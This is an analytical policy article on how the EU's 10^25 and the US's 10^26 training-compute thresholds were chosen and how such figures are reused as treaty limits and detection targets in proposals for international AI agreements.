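# Domestic AI training-compute thresholds as detection targets in international agreements

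## Training compute and three uses of a threshold

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies to an AI model or to the company that trains it. The EU AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on returning to office, placed a similar duty on American companies at 10^26 operations. Both thresholds were written for domestic rules under which companies count and report their own operations. Researchers who draft international agreements on AI now use the same thresholds, or numbers based on them, in plans for detecting states that train AI in secret. A threshold designed for company reporting may not suit that purpose.

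### What the number counts

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. To train an AI model, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model, measures its errors and slightly adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it, often hundreds of billions of them). Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used in this process, although lawyers and engineers still dispute which activities belong in the count. The figure 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large.

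The speed of a chip, or of a cluster of linked chips, is a separate quantity from total training compute and is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). A law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the reading on the speedometer. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, advised the EU to change "FLOPs" to "FLOP" in the AI Act so that nobody would mistake the total for a speed. The American order used both quantities, with a 10^26 rule for models and a separate reporting duty for computing clusters above a certain speed.

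Time connects them. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give the formula:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × training time × utilisation**

Peak speed is the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet. The Nvidia H100, which analysts often use as a unit of computing capacity, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish.

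Llama 3.1 405B illustrates the formula. Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s. If utilisation was 40%, the cluster performed about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second, or 5.7 × 10^23 per day. Erben and colleagues estimate that training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the run would have lasted about 67 days. That fits their observation that the largest runs usually take two to four months.

Their total for Llama came from another method, which needs no information about chips. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes both methods. An analyst can start from the hardware and the training time, or from the model's design and the amount of training data. For language models, the second method is a short multiplication. Processing one token (a word or a piece of a word) takes about two operations for each active parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes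 about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. Where analysts can apply both methods to the same model, the results usually agree to within a factor of two.

Estimating training compute from hardware is more practical for an outsider, because developers guard the details of their models and data more closely than the size of their clusters. But a chip runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so an estimate based only on the number of chips and weeks can be off by a factor of two, and uncertainty about utilisation can add further error.

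The formula also means that sites of different sizes can reach the same FLOP total, since half as many chips can do the same work in twice the time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, notes that a slightly smaller cluster can typically run the same job if it has slightly longer. A company filing a notice can ignore this because it knows its own total, but it matters to inspectors looking for a hidden site, since what they might actually see is a building full of chips.

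### Why regulators count operations at all

Regulators count the arithmetic operations used in training because the total is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and because they can learn it early, whereas test scores are available only once there is a model to test. A developer that is about to commit thousands of chips for months plans the run in detail. Erben and colleagues think that such a company would typically know one to three weeks before the main phase of training begins that a model will cross a threshold.

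Training compute is related to a model's capability, but only loosely. Across 231 language models in data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, models trained with more compute tended to make smaller errors in predicting the next token. Compute is much less useful for predicting whether a model can do a particular task, and a small amount of post-training (further training of an already trained model) can add a specific skill. Better algorithms also weaken the link. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that every nine months they contribute as much as doubling the training budget. Still, with the same methods, a developer who cuts compute to stay below a threshold will usually get a weaker model. Heim considers this one of the main advantages of measuring compute, since a company can tune a model to a benchmark much more easily.

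Cost follows compute more closely. Heim assumed that an hour of H100 time costs $1.80, which he called optimistic. At that price and 40% utilisation, 10^25 operations cost about $12.5 million and 10^26 about $125 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A high threshold therefore does not affect universities and small firms.

Finally, outsiders can check the figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can estimate the size of a run from that without seeing the model. This advantage makes compute attractive for treaties, but it is limited. Erben and colleagues distinguish confirming the size of a declared run from discovering an undeclared one. For a declared run, a regulator can compare the hardware estimate with an estimate from the model's design and ask the cloud provider for its records. To discover an undeclared run, the regulator has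 to rely on identity checks on cloud customers, a register of large clusters, whistleblowers, or a model that performs suspiciously well for its reported compute. Even for companies inside the EU, where officials can request information and expect an answer, Erben and colleagues conclude that comprehensive verification is probably out of reach without new legal powers or international agreements.

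### Filing, forbidding and finding

The word "threshold" covers three different uses of a number in this debate, and much confusion comes from moving between them without notice.

A *reporting threshold* determines who must file. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The training run remains legal. Heim describes the threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny. A few unnecessary filings do little harm. The National Law Review explains that California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and keeps its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test is a sensible way to choose who should carry the burden of compliance, though it would make no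 sense as a measure of danger. The regulator's workload also matters. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU figure to 10^26 because the existing one would cover more models than officials could properly examine.

A *treaty limit* sets the amount of compute above which training is forbidden, or allowed only under licence or supervision. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. They call the outright bans "strict" thresholds and the others "regulated" ones. A single agreement can contain several thresholds. In a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an international authority monitors every training run above 10^22 FLOP and permits only approved techniques. The draft bans post-training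 above 10^23 FLOP and any training run above 10^24. The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold, so a company could break this treaty with a run too small to trigger the EU's notification rule.

A *detection target* is the smallest hidden violation that a verification system is designed to catch, within a stated time and with a stated probability. For example, a target might require inspectors to find any secret cluster of 100,000 H100s within six months of its start, with a probability of 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its nuclear inspections around targets of this kind. The time limit matters because if inspectors reach the site after the run has finished, the state already has the model, and a file of its parameters is far easier to hide than a data centre.

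Proposals for AI agreements often leave the detection target unstated and use the treaty limit in its place. Koopmanschap and Barten define success in finding hidden capacity as leaving no facility above the threshold unknown. Read literally, this is a detection target equal to the treaty limit, with a 100% probability of detection. No inspectorate could promise that, judging by their own analysis. They judge that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw some 10 megawatts, are still mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. If a state does try to conceal sites, they do not think anyone can rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 10,000 figure is a *detection floor*, the smallest site that inspectors can expect to find with existing methods. It rests on a single open-source analysis, as Koopmanschap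 and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. The floor depends on the methods available, but a regime chooses its target according to which violations matter, so it can easily set a target below its floor.

A state can cheat inside its declared sites as well as in hidden buildings. Baker and colleagues warn that verification tools may be too imprecise to notice a run that uses a very small share of the world's AI compute, particularly where they rely on sensors that give approximate readings. Suppose a country declares one million H100s and the inspectors' instruments are accurate to 2%. The margin of error is then 20,000 chips, which could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. That is six times the EU's reporting threshold, and the readings would look normal. If the country declared a tenth as many chips, the same instruments could miss a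 run of only 6 × 10^24 operations. The size of run that inspectors can promise to detect therefore depends on how many chips the country owns, unlike a reporting threshold.

### One agreement, three numbers

The thresholds for these three uses can differ widely. In a hypothetical treaty, twenty states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP. Each state also requires its own companies to report training runs above 10^25 FLOP, so that governments can follow the field as it approaches the limit. The treaty's inspectors must then decide which runs they are trying to detect.

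The inspectors start from the slowest run they consider plausible, which they take to last one year because Erben and colleagues report a general belief that training runs are unlikely ever to last longer. At 40% utilisation, 10^27 operations in a year require about 80,000 H100s. To catch a run well before it ends, the inspectors set a target of finding a hidden cluster of 80,000 H100s within three months, with a probability of 90%. By then the secret run would have used about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a quarter of the limit. A state with 320,000 chips would finish in three months, so the inspectors need a shorter deadline for larger clusters. The agreement now contains a reporting threshold of 10^25, a treaty limit of 10^27, and a detection target, expressed in chips, months and a probability, that corresponds to neither.

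The thresholds also change for different reasons. If national offices receive more notices than they can handle, governments can raise the reporting threshold to 10^26 FLOP without changing the limit or the inspectors' task. If better algorithms make a run of 10^26 FLOP as dangerous as one of 10^27 used to be, the parties will want to lower the limit tenfold. The reporting rule could stay the same, but inspectors would have to find a cluster of about 8,000 H100s. That is below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to identify a data centre reliably, even when its owner doesn't try to disguise it. The parties could easily write the new limit into the treaty, but a state that secretly broke it would have a good chance of going undetected.

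## How the United States and the European Union chose their numbers

The American and European thresholds both date from the last three months of 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable model on the market. OpenAI did not publish the model's training compute, but The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo the policy non-profit wrote for policymakers late in the EU negotiations, estimated it at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. On that estimate, the American threshold of 10^26 was almost five times GPT-4's training compute, and the European threshold of 10^25 was about half of it, low enough to cover the model. No publicly known model was large enough to fall under the American order when it was issued.

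### The American figure

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis written soon after the EU deal, credits the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, with the idea of regulating capable models by their compute. It traces the exact figure to a July 2023 paper on "frontier" models, meaning general models that might be capable enough to threaten public safety.

That paper set out to write a legal definition that would apply while a company was still developing a model, so the definition had to rest on something the company knew before training began. Nobody could reliably predict what a planned model would be able to do, and the paper did not consider any existing general model dangerous enough to meet its own description. It discussed several options without definitely recommending one. The simplest was to treat any general model trained with more than a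 certain amount of compute as potentially dangerous, and the paper gave 10^26 FLOP as an example.

The paper proposed that a regulator look at models above the threshold and that developers below it have a blanket exemption, so that universities and small companies could be sure the law did not concern them. The exemption helps to explain why the threshold is so high. A footnote put the cost of 10^26 operations at nearly $100 million or more in compute alone, which only a handful of companies could pay. The paper also cited the link between compute and capability, which supports having some threshold but does not favour 10^26 over 3 × 10^25 or 10^27.

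They saw two problems with a fixed threshold. Someone could download a model trained with slightly less compute than the threshold and train it further. Models below the threshold would also become more dangerous each year as algorithms improved, so they suggested a formula that would lower the threshold as scores on standard tests rose. Neither the United States nor the EU adopted a formula.

President Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, printed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) two days later. Companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model", or intended to, had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the model's parameters against theft, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The order described such a model by the harm it might do, for example by making it easier to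 build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or evade human control. Until the Commerce Department could write a technical definition, three figures determined who had to report:

- 10^26 operations for models in general
- 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
- 10^20 operations per second, at theoretical peak, for a computing cluster in one data centre with fast internal connections

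A cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s is about 100,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations in 29 days. A hundred H100s would reach the biological threshold in the same time, for about $125,000 at the rental price Heim assumed. The biological threshold therefore covered university laboratories, which the general threshold was meant to leave out. The cluster threshold applied however the owner used the chips, and it was closer than the other two to something an outsider could observe.

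The order appeared three months after the paper and used the same general figure. The paper probably influenced the order, though the match could easily be a coincidence because the figure is a round number.

California State Senator Scott Wiener publicly defended 10^26, which he used as a threshold in his 2024 safety bill, SB 1047. The bill covered only models that had also cost at least $100 million. Investors had attacked the 10^26 figure as arbitrary. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reports Wiener's reply that companies had already tested the models then on the market for highly hazardous abilities, and that a threshold of 10^26 excluded those models. By this reasoning, the threshold marks the limit of what developers had tested, so it would have to rise once they had tested larger models and found them safe, and fall if a smaller model turned out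 to be dangerous.

Critics objected to using compute as a proxy for risk. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, saw no clear scientific support for it. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, thought that regulators had adopted the measure in good faith but that smaller, more efficient models were already making it obsolete. Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute had campaigned for the bill, replied that compute was by general consensus the best measure available. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

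### From 10^26 to 10^25 in Brussels

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use and asked little of companies that only built the underlying models. ChatGPT was released days before the Council, which represents the member states, settled its position in December 2022. The European Parliament responded in June 2023 by proposing duties for every developer of a foundation model, a general model that others can adapt to many tasks. During the final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission, support grew for putting heavier duties on only the most powerful models, and the negotiators needed a way to identify them. They began discussing compute late in the talks, and The Future Society noted that the figures under discussion ranged from 10^21 to 10^26, a hundred-thousandfold difference.

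On 28 November 2023 Spain, which then chaired the Council, sent the other member states a compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It set the compute threshold at 10^26, the same as in Biden's order a month earlier. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU would also count. A new draft on 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), lowered the threshold to 10^25. Negotiators had provisionally accepted that number by 7 December, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), which relays a report by Euractiv. They announced a political agreement on the whole Act the next day.

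| | Council text, 28 November 2023 | Compromise draft, 6 December 2023 | Article 51 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above which a model falls into the top tier by default | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 business users | A second test, in the article itself | One criterion in an annex, for case-by-case decisions | One criterion in an annex, for case-by-case decisions |
| How the Commission can change the number | Implementing acts, which give member states more say | Delegated acts, which it may adopt | Delegated acts, which it must adopt when necessary |

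The December draft doesn't explain the change, but the number of models in existence at the time suggests a reason. The Future Society counted no commercial models above 10^26, two between 10^25 and 10^26 (one from OpenAI and one, still unconfirmed, from the start-up Inflection), and eight between 10^24 and 10^25. Both drafts were meant to cover models whose capabilities match or exceed "the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" ones. A threshold of 10^26 would have excluded GPT-4 even though it would have set that standard, while a threshold of 10^25 included it. The European Commission has since described the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models so far, which fits this explanation.

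The drafts also differed in the duties they placed on companies above the threshold. Under the November draft, every developer of a general model had to evaluate it. Under the December draft, only developers in the top tier had to do so, and they also had to carry out adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and report the model's energy consumption. Limiting these duties to the top tier would have made little sense if no developers were in it yet. The negotiators may therefore have agreed to a lower threshold in exchange for lighter rules for everyone else, although the two drafts do not show what each side asked for.

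Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, thought the new figure was still too high. Two days after the deal, in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) proposed 10^24, which would have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. He believed models of that size already posed safety and cybersecurity risks that a government could not leave to the companies. He relied on the Future Society's estimate that even the strictest rules under discussion would cost a developer only about 1% of what it spends on a model of 10^24 FLOP.

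The 1% figure describes a company like OpenAI much better than a small European competitor. The Future Society estimated compliance at about €820,000 and total investment at €61 million. About €41 million of that investment was a year's pay for half of OpenAI's staff, and most of the rest was for buying chips rather than renting them. The Future Society had a reason to count purchases, because cloud companies in 2023 often lacked clusters large enough for such runs. Without the payroll, compliance comes to about 4% of the investment. A start-up that rented its chips at the price Heim later assumed would have spent about $1.25 million on the training run, not much more than on compliance.

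Hacker and Wiener also had different harms in mind. Hacker's concerns included hate speech and disinformation as well as malware and biological weapons. The EU's definition of systemic risk is similarly broad, including discrimination, damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal content. Wiener's bill was about mass casualties and damage on a comparable scale. A model needs much less training compute to produce convincing disinformation than to help design a pathogen, so a law covering both would be expected to set a lower threshold. This may explain part of the gap between the two numbers. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, which compares the EU Act with the American order, found that neither had yet settled its exact standards for identifying risk.

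### What happens when a model passes 10^25

Article 51 of the final Act puts a model in the top tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities when the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A regulator does not need to test the model first, and the burden is on the company to show that the presumption is wrong.

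Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is more cautious about the number than the article is. It describes compute as one of the relevant approximations of capability and 10^25 as an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with benchmarks. It defines "cumulative" compute as all the computation meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

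Under Article 52, the company can attach to its notice arguments that its model should not count. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if officials reject the arguments, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If they accept them, the duties end when the company hears of the decision. The company therefore gains nothing by ignoring the duties while it waits.

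The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 leave little room for such arguments. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a company has to show that its model does not pose a systemic risk in the first place, and that showing it has reduced a risk is not enough. This may mean proving that certain abilities have not emerged and will not emerge. The Commission also has wide discretion in judging whether a model matches "the most advanced" ones.

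In 2023, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier. A company that trains one now can point to many stronger models, so in principle its case for an exemption improves every year. The company must still file a notice and collect the evidence, and officials must review it.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as systemic, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, using criteria such as the number of business users. This matters because of cases like DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models came close to the frontier with comparatively little compute. An official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said that many models had probably passed the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that a developer could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models above it, but would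 also leave more capable models below it.

Under the guidelines, a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose once its training exceeds 10^23 FLOP. Unlike the 10^25 figure, this one has a published derivation: developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. Companies that modify somebody else's model normally take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. A company starting from an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore add almost 10^25 FLOP of its own without taking on those duties. The rule spares thousands of small firms that adapt existing models, but it also allows a large amount of further training without any new notice.

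Fines became possible on 2 August 2026. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### 10^26 without the order

The federal duty to report a training run of 10^26 operations ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order. State laws have since adopted the same figure. California's Governor Newsom vetoed Wiener's first bill but signed his SB 53 in September 2025. SB 53 counts any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer toward the 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed that December, also uses 10^26.

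*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an article published by Cravath, a law firm that advises AI companies, argues that a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. It accepts the need for a clear threshold but questions whether to base it on training compute, since leading laboratories have built sophisticated models with less compute than earlier models used.

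A federal order of June 2026 instead identifies the models it covers by classified benchmarks. This addresses Hooker's complaint, because a benchmark measures what a model can do. But a benchmark can be run only once the model exists, and a foreign government could not rerun a classified one to check the result.

### The pressure to raise 10^25

In 2023 the EU's threshold placed no burden on European companies. All six companies that the Future Society listed as having a model above 10^24 were American or Chinese. By mid-2025 France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Some experts favoured revising it for other reasons, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI. Erben and colleagues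 recommended raising it to 10^26, the number that the Spanish presidency had originally proposed.

The Commission can change the threshold itself by delegated act, without new legislation. It planned to brief the member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules. In February 2026, a review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same list gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, so the Commission put the number ahead of the measures of capability that Recital 111 calls for alongside it. By April it had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI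 model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

Lawmakers had a chance to change the figure themselves that summer. Parliament passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, on 16 June 2026, according to a note from the Council of the EU, and it became Regulation 2026/1744. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes the package as a response to practical problems, such as missing technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and left the compute threshold unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still has 10^25 and marks no amendment to the article. No delegated act had changed the number by that date either.

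The number of models above the 10^25 threshold has grown quickly. The Future Society found two at the end of 2023, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30, from 12 developers. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions also gives "more than 30" for May 2026, but that figure comes from Epoch's data and is probably too low, since Epoch had already counted that many a year earlier. Far fewer models have passed 10^26. ABC News reported in September 2024 that no public model had done so, but Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, passed it.

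Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. Their 90% interval is 103 to 306 models for 10^25 and 45 to 148 for 10^26. Even 45 is more than Epoch's mid-2025 count of models above the EU threshold. If the forecast is right, raising the European threshold to 10^26 would leave officials with fewer models to supervise for a few years, after which they would have as many as when France and Germany first complained.

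Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Such a threshold would match the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities better than any fixed number, since both refer to the most advanced models at the time. But a company would need to know the size of its competitors' largest runs to work out whether it had to report its own.

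## How the numbers entered treaty and verification proposals

By the summer of 2023, researchers were putting compute thresholds into plans for international agreements, before the United States or the EU had settled on a figure. The American 10^26 and the EU's 10^25 have since appeared in several of these plans, but a matching number is weak evidence that a plan took its figure from domestic law. Authors who want a round figure near the training compute of the largest existing models have only two or three powers of ten to choose from, so some of them will agree by chance. A proposal's date is better evidence, as is any reason its authors give for their figure.

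### Proposals older than the laws

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals that had appeared since 2023. Two of the earliest used figures that neither government later adopted. In August 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24 FLOP for a scheme in which an international body would certify states that regulate their AI companies properly, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty from the same year reserved training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and banned all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

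In October 2023, ahead of a British summit on AI safety, the policy paper *Taking control* (Miotti 2023) recommended a worldwide ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, with an exception for a single international laboratory. Companies training somewhat smaller models would have to convince a regulator that the models were safe. Andrea Miotti, who worked for the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, wrote the paper with Akash Wasil.

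The paper describes 10^24 as "around the size of ChatGPT" and adds that the vast majority of AI development uses far less. It also cites GPT-4's high score on the American bar exam, predictions by AI executives that human-level AI was a few years away, and a 1998 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the human brain in the 2020s. These points support a cap near the models of the time, but only the comparison with ChatGPT leads to 10^24. Moravec's forecast was about the processing power of computers, so it does not imply a total for a training run. The paper also warns that somebody might build human-level AI outside the international laboratory if the cap is too low, which is backwards because a lower cap would forbid more.

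*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out the plan as treaty articles. States would prohibit anyone, including their armed forces, from developing, possessing or using a model above 10^24 FLOP, and would regulate everything above 10^21. The Future Society counted about ten commercial models above 10^24 at the end of 2023, so states would have had to withdraw GPT-4 and several of its competitors. A single H100 at 40% utilisation would reach the lower limit in 29 days, which costs about $1,250 at the rental price Heim assumed. The draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers mostly train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so on a literal reading much of a modern training run would not count.

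Miotti expected a compute threshold to pass from domestic law into a treaty. In the policy paper's timeline, one country, for example the United States or Britain, first bans training runs above a certain size by government order, then drafts the treaty. President Biden signed an order with a compute threshold at the end of October 2023, the month the paper appeared, but it only required companies to report training runs above it.

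Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute arrived at 10^25 independently of the EU AI Act. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023) called for a hard limit on computation. Miotti's October paper cites the essay under an earlier title. In the version of 17 November, Aguirre took the figure of 10^25 from estimates of GPT-4's training compute. EU negotiators did not lower their threshold to that level until 6 December.

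### An agency built on domestic rules

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) started from domestic laws. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wrote in September 2024, when the American order was still in force, that 10^26 FLOP had "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny". As evidence, Belfield listed the American order, the EU AI Act, a draft Chinese AI law and the work of the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. These examples support the claim that several governments had chosen compute as their measure, but they don't establish a common number, since the EU Act used 10^25 FLOP.

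Belfield justifies the threshold as domestic regulators do, arguing that governments need to act before anyone can test the model and that few companies would be affected. Under the plan, companies would keep reporting to their own governments. An International AI Agency, modeled on the IAEA, would check that each government's rules worked. A second agreement, which Belfield compares to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would allow only states with certified rules to import the most advanced chips. A country could therefore lose its supply of these chips if its government failed to police companies' filings.

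Belfield also wants regulators to look for unreported training runs. Auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centres and could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answered late might be busy with an undeclared run. The offence is training a frontier model without notice, so the reporting threshold also determines which runs the auditors look for.

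Belfield thinks it is feasible to detect such runs because frontier training needs "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure". He thinks a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is possible by 2030 and expects governments to raise the threshold as the largest runs grow. But a state might be able to train a dangerous model in 2030 with far less compute than the largest company uses, and the raised threshold would no longer cover that run. Belfield accepts that the plan makes much less sense if algorithms improve sharply or developers get better at spreading a run over many sites.

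### A licence at 10^25 and a ban at 10^27

*A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti and Bilge wrote with Dave Kasten and James Newport, sets much higher thresholds than either man's earlier treaty. It requires a licence for training above 10^25 FLOP and bans training above 10^27. Miotti's treaty, a year earlier, regulated training from 10^21 FLOP and banned it from 10^24. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and his co-authors prefer compute to the number of parameters because governments can monitor it more easily. This does not explain why they chose these particular amounts.

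The higher figures made the later plan much easier for governments to accept, whether or not they were raised for that reason. The 2023 treaty would have outlawed products that millions of people were using, while a ban at 10^27 would not have affected any public model in 2024, since none was then known to have passed even 10^26.

ControlAI, the group behind the international plan, also wants individual countries to adopt the licence in national law, with the same threshold. Its brief for the United States describes the threshold only as "set at 10^25 FLOP" and models the regulator on industrial safety boards. Another brief, for use in any country, uses the same figure and would require applicants to present detailed plans for reducing risk.

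In March 2025 Aguirre published a new version of the 2023 essay with the same two thresholds, a licence requirement above 10^25 and a ban above 10^27. He argues in the summary that hard caps would prevent AI from becoming too powerful or operating too quickly. Any cap low enough would do that, so the argument does not justify 10^27 in particular.

Both plans also limit computing speed. *A Narrow Path* sets a ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre sets one of 10^20. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the lower ceiling would need almost eight years to perform 10^27 operations, so the speed limit would stop nearly every forbidden run long before the limit on total compute did. At Aguirre's ceiling, the same run would take about nine and a half months. The American order had also used 10^20 FLOP/s, but as the speed above which owners had to report a cluster. Aguirre's summary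 mentions no such rule and justifies the limit by the danger of AI that operates too fast.

### Precedent and pause in 2025

Scholefield and colleagues, also writing in March 2025, describe the domestic thresholds as "setting a precedent" for international proposals. They observe that most of the proposals use lower figures, with examples from 10^21 to 10^25. The figures differ partly because Trager, Bilge and Miotti published theirs before the EU settled on 10^25, so they had no European precedent to follow. The remaining example, from the campaign group PauseAI, sets a threshold of 10^25 and also covers models likely to be more capable than GPT-4.

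Their own proposed treaty does not fix a threshold. National AI safety institutes would set it, decide how to count compute, and revise both over time. Above the threshold, the institutes would test models during development, and governments would have to pause any project the institutes judged too dangerous. The treaty would cover military and civilian models and would need both the United States and China. This arrangement could easily bring domestic thresholds into a treaty later. The EU's AI Office, for instance, belongs to the international network of these institutes and also helps run the AI Act.

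Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) link their proposal to domestic law more openly in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would stop training above a critical threshold anywhere in the world. They see it as an advantage that a compute threshold builds on the EU AI Act and the former US executive order. They mention 10^25 once, as an example from "regulatory proposals", and conflate a ban with a reporting rule by calling it an "initial ceiling" that triggers "higher scrutiny" when a developer crosses it.

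The earlier paper never explicitly proposes a ban on training above 10^25, but Koopmanschap and Barten record its proposal as a ban at that figure. Raymond Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the entry probably reflects the earlier paper's intended meaning.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* followed in November 2025 and uses neither legal figure. The proposed agreement would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to deal with the risks. Its ban on training begins at 10^24 FLOP, as Miotti's did in 2023. An agreement that has to last that long must allow for improvements in algorithms, which favours a low limit.

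### Four proposals with numbers and four without

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds from eight proposals that describe in detail how to verify or enforce an agreement. Four of the eight state a number:

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Speed banned above | Speed regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none |
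| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | none | 16 H100s (monitoring) |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s (licence) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s (licence) |

*A Narrow Path* also requires a licence for post-training that makes a model more capable, however much compute it uses.

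The EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP appears three times in the table, once as a ban and twice as the point where licensing starts. The American figure of 10^26 does not appear. The thresholds for bans span a factor of a thousand. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat larger than the one behind Llama 3.1 405B, would be illegal under the first two proposals and would need a licence under the other two.

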